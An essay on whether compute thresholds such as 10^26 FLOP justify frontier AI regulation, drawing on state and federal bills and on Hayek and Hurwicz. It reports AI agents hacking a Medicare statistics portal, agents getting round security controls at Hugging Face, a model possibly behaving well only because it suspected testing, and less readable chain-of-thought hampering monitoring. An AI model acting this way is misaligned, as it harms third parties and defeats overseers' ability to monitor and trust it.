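# The justification of compute thresholds in frontier AI regulation

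## What a compute threshold is and the argument for using one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law applies to an artificial intelligence model or to the company that trained it. Legislators use such thresholds to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, while exempting smaller projects. The first threshold to take effect was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The European Union adopted one in 2024, California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. In July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would write one into federal law.

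The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure because it does not describe what the model can do, much less what people will do with it. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. They argue that regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules for particular dangers, and that until they do, a measure that identifies roughly the right companies is better than nothing. This argument rests on several independent claims.

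### Counting the computation

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer splits text into short pieces called tokens, runs them through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. American statutes also count integer operations.

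A threshold of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) is a total number of operations, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of a good AI chip of the early 2020s, would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. A hundred thousand of them would take just under twelve days if they never had to wait for data, but in practice they do have to wait.

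A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from two numbers that it chooses itself: the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. The six has a simple origin. As the model makes its prediction for one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much, 4N, because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals that pass between the model's layers. That makes 6N operations for each token, and the run has D tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only a part of their parameters on any one token, N should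 be the part in use.

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both numbers. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 38 percent of California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

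The formula covers only the main training run, but the legal count can include more, so a model that falls below a threshold by the formula can still exceed it in law. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and most published estimates count only the final run of the initial training stage. The EU counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

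### The triggers in law

A rule's trigger is the test that decides whom it covers. Compute is one possible trigger, and legislators often combine it with a financial test. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to produce (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its successor, SB 53, dropped the cost test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that much. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

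New York's legislature first passed its own version and then replaced it. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same two figures as California's, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, adds a revenue floor of $50 million even for ordinary frontier developers. Nobody has formally introduced that draft, but in July the same two members and four colleagues introduced a bill that grew out of its frontier provisions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has no revenue floor for ordinary frontier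 developers and sorts the larger ones by both revenue and AI spending.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Governor Newsom vetoed it | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in cost |
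| California SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Over 10^26 operations and over $50 million revenue; heavier tier above $500 million |
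| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Over 10^26 operations; second tier above $50 million revenue with at least $1 billion of AI spending; third tier above $5 billion with at least $10 billion (both over 36 months) |

Every American measure in the table sets its compute threshold at 10^26, apart from the separate figure for biological models. The agreement is weaker evidence for that number than it looks, because the later drafters plainly worked from the earlier texts. The New York and Illinois definitions are worded almost identically to California's.

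### Who is covered, and what they must do

A regulator of frontier AI has to decide which developers the rules cover and what those developers must do. A compute threshold determines only which developers are covered. Similarly, a highway authority that requires every truck above a certain weight to stop for inspection still has to decide how good the brakes must be, and refining the weight limit would not help it do so.

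The three state laws, for example, use the same triggers but impose different duties. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an official in the Department of Commerce would set each threshold to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the others. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

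People on both sides of the debate confuse the question of which developers to regulate with the question of what those developers should do. Nobody proposes counting operations as a safety measure, yet a critic may object, correctly but irrelevantly, that the count does not make a model safe. The same objection would apply to the weight limit for trucks. Defenders make the less obvious mistake of arguing that regulators should use compute because they do not know enough to write targeted standards, which are rules stating the safety measures or results that a particular danger calls for. That ignorance is about what developers should do, and showing that compute is the right way to choose the developers requires further premises about compute itself.

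### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument for compute thresholds runs as follows:

1. Some frontier models could do severe harm that their developers would not fully pay for.
2. Regulators cannot yet write targeted standards against that harm.
3. Waiting until they can would cost more than acting crudely now.
4. Training compute picks out the risky models well enough.
5. No other trigger does better, given what regulators know.
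6. Over-inclusion, the covering of harmless models, is cheap, because few developers are caught.

Conclusion: regulators should now place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold.

Much of this argument already appears in the debate, but in separate places. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) comes close to premise 2 when it describes AI as a technology "that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes points similar to premises 4, 5 and 6. It says that compute corresponds to performance, with some surprising leaps; that thresholds are "currently one of the best options available" for finding high-risk models; and that the cost of large training runs keeps small companies, universities and individual researchers outside their scope. California's legislators gave a version of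 premise 6 in the opening findings of SB 53, which describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

If premises 1, 2 and 3 are true, regulators should impose some duties before anyone can write good ones. These premises do not settle who should bear those duties, and someone who accepts all three could still prefer to select developers by revenue or by tests of what their models can do. How to select developers depends on premises 4, 5 and 6. Someone could also reject premise 2 and keep the threshold. A regulator who had a perfect standard for preventing the misuse of models in biology would still need to specify which developers had to meet it, and might well do so in FLOP.

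Several of the premises are matters of degree, and the weaker one is, the stronger another must be. If compute is a poor guide to danger, a threshold will catch many harmless models, and the argument then needs the burden of regulating them to be very small. Premise 6 doesn't help with the opposite error, under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes regulation however few developers are above it. Nothing in the argument shows that this error does little harm, so here the argument depends entirely on premise 4. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the same findings, conceding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

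### Premise 1: harm that developers would not fully pay for

The state laws quantify severe harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

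That such harm is possible would not by itself justify a law. Companies take precautions against accidents without being told to, because accidents are expensive. The case for regulation is that part of the expense falls on other people, which economists call an externality, and that a company will then buy too little safety even if it calculates perfectly. Suppose that a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one in a thousand. On average it prevents $50 million of damage, so it is worth buying. Now suppose that the developer expects to pay no more than $5 billion of the damage, whatever happens. To the developer the same precaution is worth $5 million, and it will not buy. (The numbers are invented; the result holds whenever the developer's share of the loss is small enough.)

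One reason a developer might not pay for all the harm it causes is that it cannot pay more than it has. A company just over California's revenue threshold takes in about $500 million a year, so the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic, $1 billion, equals two years of its gross revenue. This matters much less for the largest developers. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years and could presumably find $1 billion for a judgment. Such a company might still pay less than the full amount if the catastrophe were large enough, or because it is difficult to prove who caused the harm. A victim may have to show that the model made a material difference, and that the fault does not lie with the person who misused it or the firm that built it into a product. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue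 that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. It is reasonable to let a defendant argue this, but it means that developers can expect to avoid paying for some of the harm.

Developers do have their own reasons to be careful. They face lawsuits and lose customers after a public failure, and California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. This is consistent with the premise, which is only that developers would not *fully* pay for the harm they cause. Still, the share they would not pay for matters for how much a law should require, and nobody has measured it. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. His warning restates the externality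 argument but adds no evidence about the size of that share.

Some evidence of harm to outsiders comes from a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It dates the breach to June, while *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives July 18, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The public learned of the breach in late September, after what *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described as months of delay by the company. The government may also have caused some of the delay, as *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age,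 2026) reported emails and texts that revealed "delays and worries in Canberra".

The damage seems to have been slight. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected. The case is good evidence for the part of premise 1 about burdens on others, because the government had to investigate and respond to a breach it could not have prevented at the source. It is poor evidence for the part about severe harm.

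The breach also shows that a compute threshold alone does not determine what a developer must report. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer by the 10^26 test. Yet under the three state laws, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and on the facts reported so far, the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition. A regulator who wanted reports of similar breaches would have to change the reporting duty, because moving the compute threshold would make no difference.

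The main objection to premise 1 is that its catastrophic part remains speculative. The statutes give this objection some support. California's legislators found only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and New York's adopted nearly the same sentence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which favours thresholds, also describes the degree of risk from current models as a subject of debate and places the catastrophic and existential risks in the future. A statistics portal is far removed from 50 deaths, and a sceptic can fairly ask why the law should treat the first as a sign of the second.

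Part of this objection has weakened in the past year. California's findings name hacking by AI and loss of control among the dangers, and both have now happened on a modest scale. Besides the Australian incident, the lawyer Goli Mahdavi described one in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mahdavi, hundreds of agents worked together, got round security controls and compromised the infrastructure of third parties. For cyberattacks, only the potential severity is still speculative. Neither incident bears on biological weapons, so the sceptic's objection there is about as strong as before.

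A defender can reply that premise 1 is only that some models *could* do severe harm, not that they will, and that a small chance of a large loss is itself a cost. If a developer has one chance in a hundred each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year, most of which might fall on others. This reply is sound, but it depends on a probability, and nobody can show that one in a hundred is a better estimate than one in ten thousand, which would reduce the expected loss to $100,000 a year. The defender also cannot make up for the missing probability by imagining larger disasters, since that method would justify almost any rule against almost any technology.

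The premise is therefore strong enough to support a law that demands little, such as a published safety plan and prompt reports of serious incidents, because even a fairly low probability of catastrophe would justify the expense. A law that let officials halt the training of a model would need much better evidence than the breach of a statistics portal.

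## What regulators do not know, and why

Premise 2 is that regulators cannot yet write targeted standards against severe harm from frontier models. This may be because the relevant facts are scattered among thousands of people, because a company is keeping them to itself, or because nobody knows them. Economists have studied the first two situations since the 1940s, at first in a debate over whether a government could plan an economy.

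### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The best-known account of what an authority cannot know is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that no planner knows everything about what people want and what resources exist, because this information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate people. If a planner had all of it, finding the best allocation of resources would be a matter of logic. Hayek therefore saw the real problem as how a society can use knowledge that no single person has.

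Hayek then separated two sorts of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command it, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. The experts lack knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, may know which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager may know of a machine standing idle. People learn much of this on the job, after their formal training ends. They also could not easily put a good deal of it into words, a point Hayek developed in later work.

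Knowledge of this kind also goes out of date, so a planner cannot collect it once and draw up a plan to last for years. Statistics cannot keep the planner informed, because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices make up for this. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

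Two features of this argument limit how far it applies to AI safety. First, Hayek exempted scientific questions, which he was ready to leave to experts, and whether a language model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus is largely a scientific question. Second, he thought people on the spot decide well because they learn from prices how their choices affect others. A manufacturer pays more for tin when it is scarce, but a developer faces no higher price when its model becomes more dangerous to strangers. Premise 1 describes this gap.

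### Hurwicz on the incentive to misreport

Hayek asked whether people could pass on what they know to an authority, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked whether they would want to. If an authority uses people's reports to decide what they must do, some of them will gain by misreporting what they know. In the early 1970s, Hurwicz called a procedure "incentive-compatible" if nobody can gain by misreporting. He showed that even in a simple economy with a few traders, no procedure can always make honest reporting every trader's best choice, reach an efficient result, and leave nobody worse off than if they had not taken part.

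The invented precaution from the discussion of premise 1 costs the developer $20 million and prevents $50 million of damage on average, of which the developer would bear only $5 million. A regulator who knew these figures would require the precaution. But if the regulator knows only the benefit and has to ask the developer about the cost, the developer can answer $60 million, and the regulator will drop the requirement. The developer then saves $20 million and bears $5 million in expected damage, so it gains $15 million by lying.

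The regulator could avoid needing an honest estimate from the developer by charging any developer that goes without the precaution $45 million, the share of the expected damage that others would bear. The developer would then buy the precaution, because it costs $20 million and going without it costs $50 million. But to set the charge, the regulator still has to know the $50 million figure, which came from an assumed change of one in a thousand in the probability of an accident. A better procedure might get the developer to reveal that probability if it is hiding it, but not if nobody knows it.

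### Dispersed, private and missing knowledge

Regulators can lack three kinds of knowledge. Dispersed knowledge is spread across so many people that no authority could gather it all. Private knowledge belongs to a firm that may have reason to withhold it. Missing knowledge is what nobody has yet, including the developers.

An authority facing dispersed knowledge does best to leave the decision to the people who have it. If the knowledge is private, it can compel disclosure or reward it. Neither approach helps with missing knowledge, which only research can supply, and until it does, the authority has to decide how cautious to be. Sorting some practical questions of frontier safety by the kind of ignorance involved gives the following:

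| Question | Who knows the answer | Kind of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which legitimate biologists would a filter on virus questions obstruct? | The biologists and the firms that serve them | Dispersed | Leave the fine-tuning to them |
| Which of a developer's training tasks rewards bad behaviour? | Individual engineers, if anyone | Dispersed, inside one firm | Leave the fix to the engineers |
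| Which safeguards does a developer already run internally? | The developer | Private | Compel or reward disclosure |
| How capable are its unreleased models? | The developer | Private | Compel or reward disclosure |
| How much does a model help someone to make a pathogen? | The developer has test results; laboratory workers have the practical skills; nobody knows the effect on a real attempt | Dispersed, private and missing | Disclosure, then research and caution |
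| Will a model that behaves well in tests behave well elsewhere? | Nobody | Missing | Research and caution |

Knowledge of training tasks is the closest to what Hayek's shipper knows. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A flaw in the reward for even one of them can strengthen misbehaviour. The company's own executives could hardly keep track of thousands of such details, and a government office could not. A regulator who tried to specify the rewards would make the mistake Hayek described.

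The pathogen question involves all three kinds of ignorance. A developer can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the real task. The results are private knowledge until the developer releases them, which a law could require. What the results imply about a real attempt is missing knowledge, because nobody can run that experiment. Success also depends on laboratory skills that people learn by practice and seldom write down, which is dispersed knowledge in Hayek's sense. A standard that forbade any model from raising an attacker's chance of success by more than, say, one percent would depend on a quantity that nobody can measure.

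Much of the information regulators lack is private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish, which is sometimes candid. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 report discusses a model reserved for internal use, somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, and an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. No outsider could have discovered either of these things by testing Anthropic's public products.

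Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides hiding faults. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a sudden jump in the ability of Anthropic's models, quotes the company's explanation that human researchers, not AI, made the identifiable advances. Anthropic conceded that its most direct evidence for this was the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive research. A firm in this position may be willing to tell a regulator what it would never tell a competitor, so a duty to report in confidence could give regulators information that a duty to publish would not.

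What an outside evaluator can learn and publish depends heavily on the company's consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. By November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them against that evidence.

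### What the developers cannot explain

METR saw the redacted material but still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it showed. Disclosure therefore gave METR roughly the developer's own limited understanding. A regulator who could compel Anthropic to disclose everything it knew on this subject would have been left with the same uncertainty.

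A company's published conclusions can also suggest more knowledge than it has, so outsiders may think it is withholding evidence that doesn't exist. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used its models, but METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions made it too weak to show much about the overall risk.

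The clearest statements about missing knowledge came in an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The proposal suggests that OpenAI did not think this ability was good enough yet. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), referred openly to "our uncertainties about alignment", which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

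Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, worried that a limit on loss would backfire because developers would make up for weaker pretraining with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. His evidence, as 机器之心 reported it, included an automated audit of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the model with the weakest pretraining, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the one with the strongest. This suggests that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align, but Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be being tested, and it may have behaved well only for that reason. Kaplan accepted that the evidence was preliminary.

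OpenAI was concerned about pretraining itself. Developers can monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan did not dispute this, and added that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. On balance, he still thought that limiting pretraining alone was more dangerous.

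Two companies with full access to their own models therefore disagree about which stage of training creates more danger. A regulator who wrote a detailed standard for either stage would be guessing at the answer to an open scientific question. Their disagreement is the best evidence for premise 2, though it covers only standards that depend on the answer. Regulators can require developers to secure their models against theft, or to keep records of what their agents do, without a theory of alignment.

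### Whether regulators should stay out

People have concluded from Hayek that governments should leave industries alone. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that Hayek's argument had for decades been the basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation. Applied to frontier AI, the reasoning would be that developers know their models better than any official does, so they should make the decisions about safety.

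Leaving decisions to the people closest to the facts is often right when knowledge is dispersed. The argument for doing so is much weaker when knowledge is private, since a company that knows about a danger and would suffer little of the harm has the information to act well but not the motive. The argument does not apply when knowledge is missing, because nobody has it. Anthropic's engineers know more about Fable 5.2 than a government office does, but they cannot say for certain why it scored well in the audit, and they still would not know if the decision were left to them.

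Someone who opposes intervention can reply that competition creates knowledge as well as using it. If developers are free to try different safeguards, the industry will learn which ones work, whereas a standard could freeze today's practice. This is a serious objection to detailed standards, and Hayek himself emphasised that competition is a way of discovering things. But this learning depends on feedback, such as the rise in costs that a firm soon sees after buying the wrong machine. A firm with inadequate protection against a rare catastrophe may see nothing wrong for years, and its competitors will learn nothing from it either.

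Hayek himself did not draw this sweeping conclusion. In 1945 he was arguing against directing a whole economy by a single plan. In *The Road to Serfdom*, published the year before, he accepted that a government could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, provided that the benefits exceeded the costs. A law on dangerous AI models is much more like a rule about poisons than a plan for a whole economy.

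Acemoglu went further and used Hayek to argue for regulation. He did not think AI could rescue central planning by processing all the information that human planners could not, partly because the knowledge Hayek had in mind cannot be reduced to statistics, and partly because the concentration of power would be dangerous however good the calculations were. He pointed out that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as he could. He also noted that Alphabet and Microsoft were leading the development of a technology that centralises information, and he could imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. Anyone who values decentralisation for Hayek's reasons may therefore have to embrace regulation to protect it.

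Acemoglu's argument is a good answer to people who cite Hayek against any rule at all. Hayek himself described monopoly, in which planning passes to organised industries, as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. But the argument gives little support to compute thresholds, because it concerns who controls information, and the natural remedies for that are measures such as competition policy and limits on the control of data. A law could make every large developer publish a safety plan without changing the concentration that worries Acemoglu. His argument also weakens the claim that regulators cannot know enough, because a government can obtain knowledge that a few firms have already collected more easily than knowledge scattered across an economy.

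### General rules announced in advance

Hayek himself concluded that governments should bind themselves to general rules, announced in advance, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers and plan accordingly. He argued for this in *The Road to Serfdom* and at greater length in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), which required laws to be general, known and certain, and equal for everyone. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* contends that his account of the limits of human knowledge shaped his jurisprudence as much as his economic theory. A legislator who cannot foresee particular cases can still make a rule that lets other people deal with them.

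A compute threshold gives developers certainty about whether a law will apply, because they can estimate their training compute before they start. They would not have that certainty under a law that covered any model an official considered dangerous.

It is less clear whether compute thresholds are general. The statutes name no company, but a description in general terms can still single somebody out. The German tariff of 1902 set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month of each summer above 800 metres, which favoured the Swiss without naming Switzerland. A threshold that only a few firms can reach might work the same way. Hayek's test for a legal distinction was whether people inside and outside the group could equally recognise it as justified. There is no such agreement about where to set a compute threshold. Anthropic has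 wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, as 机器之心 reported. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a cutoff could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

A more basic difficulty is that a threshold specifies only who must comply with a rule, not what they must do. Hayek could have recognised "Developers above 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety plan" as a general rule, whether or not he thought it a good one. "Developers above 10^26 FLOP must do whatever the agency thinks necessary" has the same threshold but gives officials the open-ended discretion he objected to. Whether a compute law respects the limits of official knowledge therefore depends mostly on the duties it imposes.

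Predictability also matters less for compute thresholds than for the rule of the road, Hayek's favourite kind of example. Driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, provided everyone knows which side to use. But the choice between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 matters even if everyone knows the rule, because a threshold set too high lets dangerous models through.

### Whether ignorance undermines the line as well

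Legislators need knowledge to set a compute threshold as well as to write a standard, though defenders of thresholds tend to treat ignorance as a problem for standards and a reason to prefer thresholds. If the threshold is supposed to mark the point at which models become dangerous, legislators have to know where that point is, and nobody does. The same gap in knowledge prevents a precise standard for pathogens. If the threshold is only supposed to separate frontier models from the rest, legislators need to know how much compute frontier models use, which developers know but mostly keep private.

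Outside estimates of training compute proved poor at the end of 2026. On November 30 Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reported. Within a week Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) had guessed 3 × 10^26 for a group of Claude models. After the disclosure the commenter suggested that Anthropic might have trained them on half as many chips as first supposed. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure the year before, when it told a writer privately that its Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced.

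California, New York and Illinois had all set their thresholds at 10^26 before McCandlish's disclosure. The disclosure showed that informed people had been mistaken about the quantity to which those thresholds apply. Anthropic may still fall under the laws, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" allows for several exceptions.

Regulators' ignorance still does less damage to a compute threshold than to a standard. Developers know how much compute they use, and a law can require them to report it, but no law can require them to report how a model will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. A mistaken standard can also increase risk. If Kaplan is right, a cap on pretraining loss would push developers towards a riskier way of training, while a misplaced threshold for publishing safety plans would mainly produce too many plans or too few.

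Covering too few companies is a worse error than covering too many, and harder to notice. A company covered needlessly will complain, but one just below the threshold has no reason to come forward, and the regulator will hear nothing about its models unless something goes wrong. If regulators use a threshold because they know too little, they also have reason to collect compute figures from developers somewhat below it, so that they can find out when they have put it in the wrong place.

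### Unavoidable ignorance and work left undone

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, blamed AI safety advocates for the state of the law, saying they had produced FLOP limits when they should have produced technical standards. Yo Shavit, who has also worked at OpenAI and in 2023 published a scheme for verifying how much compute developers use, defended the limits. If Achiam is right, premise 2 describes a failure of effort and is a poor excuse for crude rules.

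Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 defence of thresholds that circulated again during the exchange, proposed that regulators use compute to decide which models need testing for dangerous capabilities, and restrict a model only if the results justified it. On this view, the threshold is partly a way to acquire knowledge, since governments can use it to decide where to look before anyone knows what a good standard would contain. This answers part of Achiam's complaint, but somebody still has to decide which test results are unacceptable and what a developer must then do. A legislature can put that off indefinitely while the threshold gives the impression of progress.

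California's record suggests that some of the work was simply late. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations in September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. By November he was announcing next steps on mandatory safety standards. Regulators in 2026 can learn from incidents that their predecessors could not, but nothing in the science stopped the agencies from starting in 2024. Pho (2026) described a gap in the state's law in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Ignorance was not the main reason for that gap, since the legislature had already named hacking by AI among the dangers, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake.

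Regulation of older technologies was delayed in both ways. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047 with earlier regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm or had unintended effects, and recommends technical expertise and rules that can adapt. When steamboat boilers kept exploding in the 1820s and 1830s, American engineers disagreed about the cause, so no legislator could have written a sound standard. The federal government helped to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, whose committee began work in 1830 and reported on the causes in 1836. Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspections but did not define a safe boiler. It set pressure limits and compulsory tests only in 1852, sixteen years after the committee's report.

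Achiam's complaint is fair about standards that needed no secret information or new science, such as a sensible definition of a reportable incident, but less fair about standards for what happens inside the companies. Safety advocates could not see which safeguards the developers used or how well those safeguards worked, and even METR, with far better access than most outsiders, could not publish most of its best evidence. The people best placed to draft those standards worked for the developers. On questions where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree, nobody could have drafted reliable standards.

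Premise 2 therefore applies to fewer standards than its defenders suggest. Regulators cannot yet write a standard that depends on predicting how a model will behave outside its tests, or how much it will improve an attacker's chances. But they could already require secure storage of models, records of what agents do, and confidential reports of test results, so ignorance is not a good explanation for why the law lacks such requirements where it does.

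## When a crude rule is better than a precise one

Regulators who cannot yet write a good safety standard can wait until they can, or adopt a cruder rule now. According to premise 3, waiting would be worse. Whether that is true depends partly on how long the better rule would take to write and partly on whether the crude one would hinder it.

### What precision costs

Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1970s. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) compares the benefits and drawbacks of making a law more precise. A detailed rule is harder to write, because legislators have to collect information and agree on every line. It is easier to apply, because people can read what it requires and courts have less to decide. But it also gives wrong results in some cases that nobody foresaw. A legislature should therefore add detail only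 while the benefits of each addition outweigh the drawbacks.

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), built on this work with the example of a US federal rule that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. He compared it with a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and with a set of tables that would disqualify pilots by combinations of factors such as age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours.

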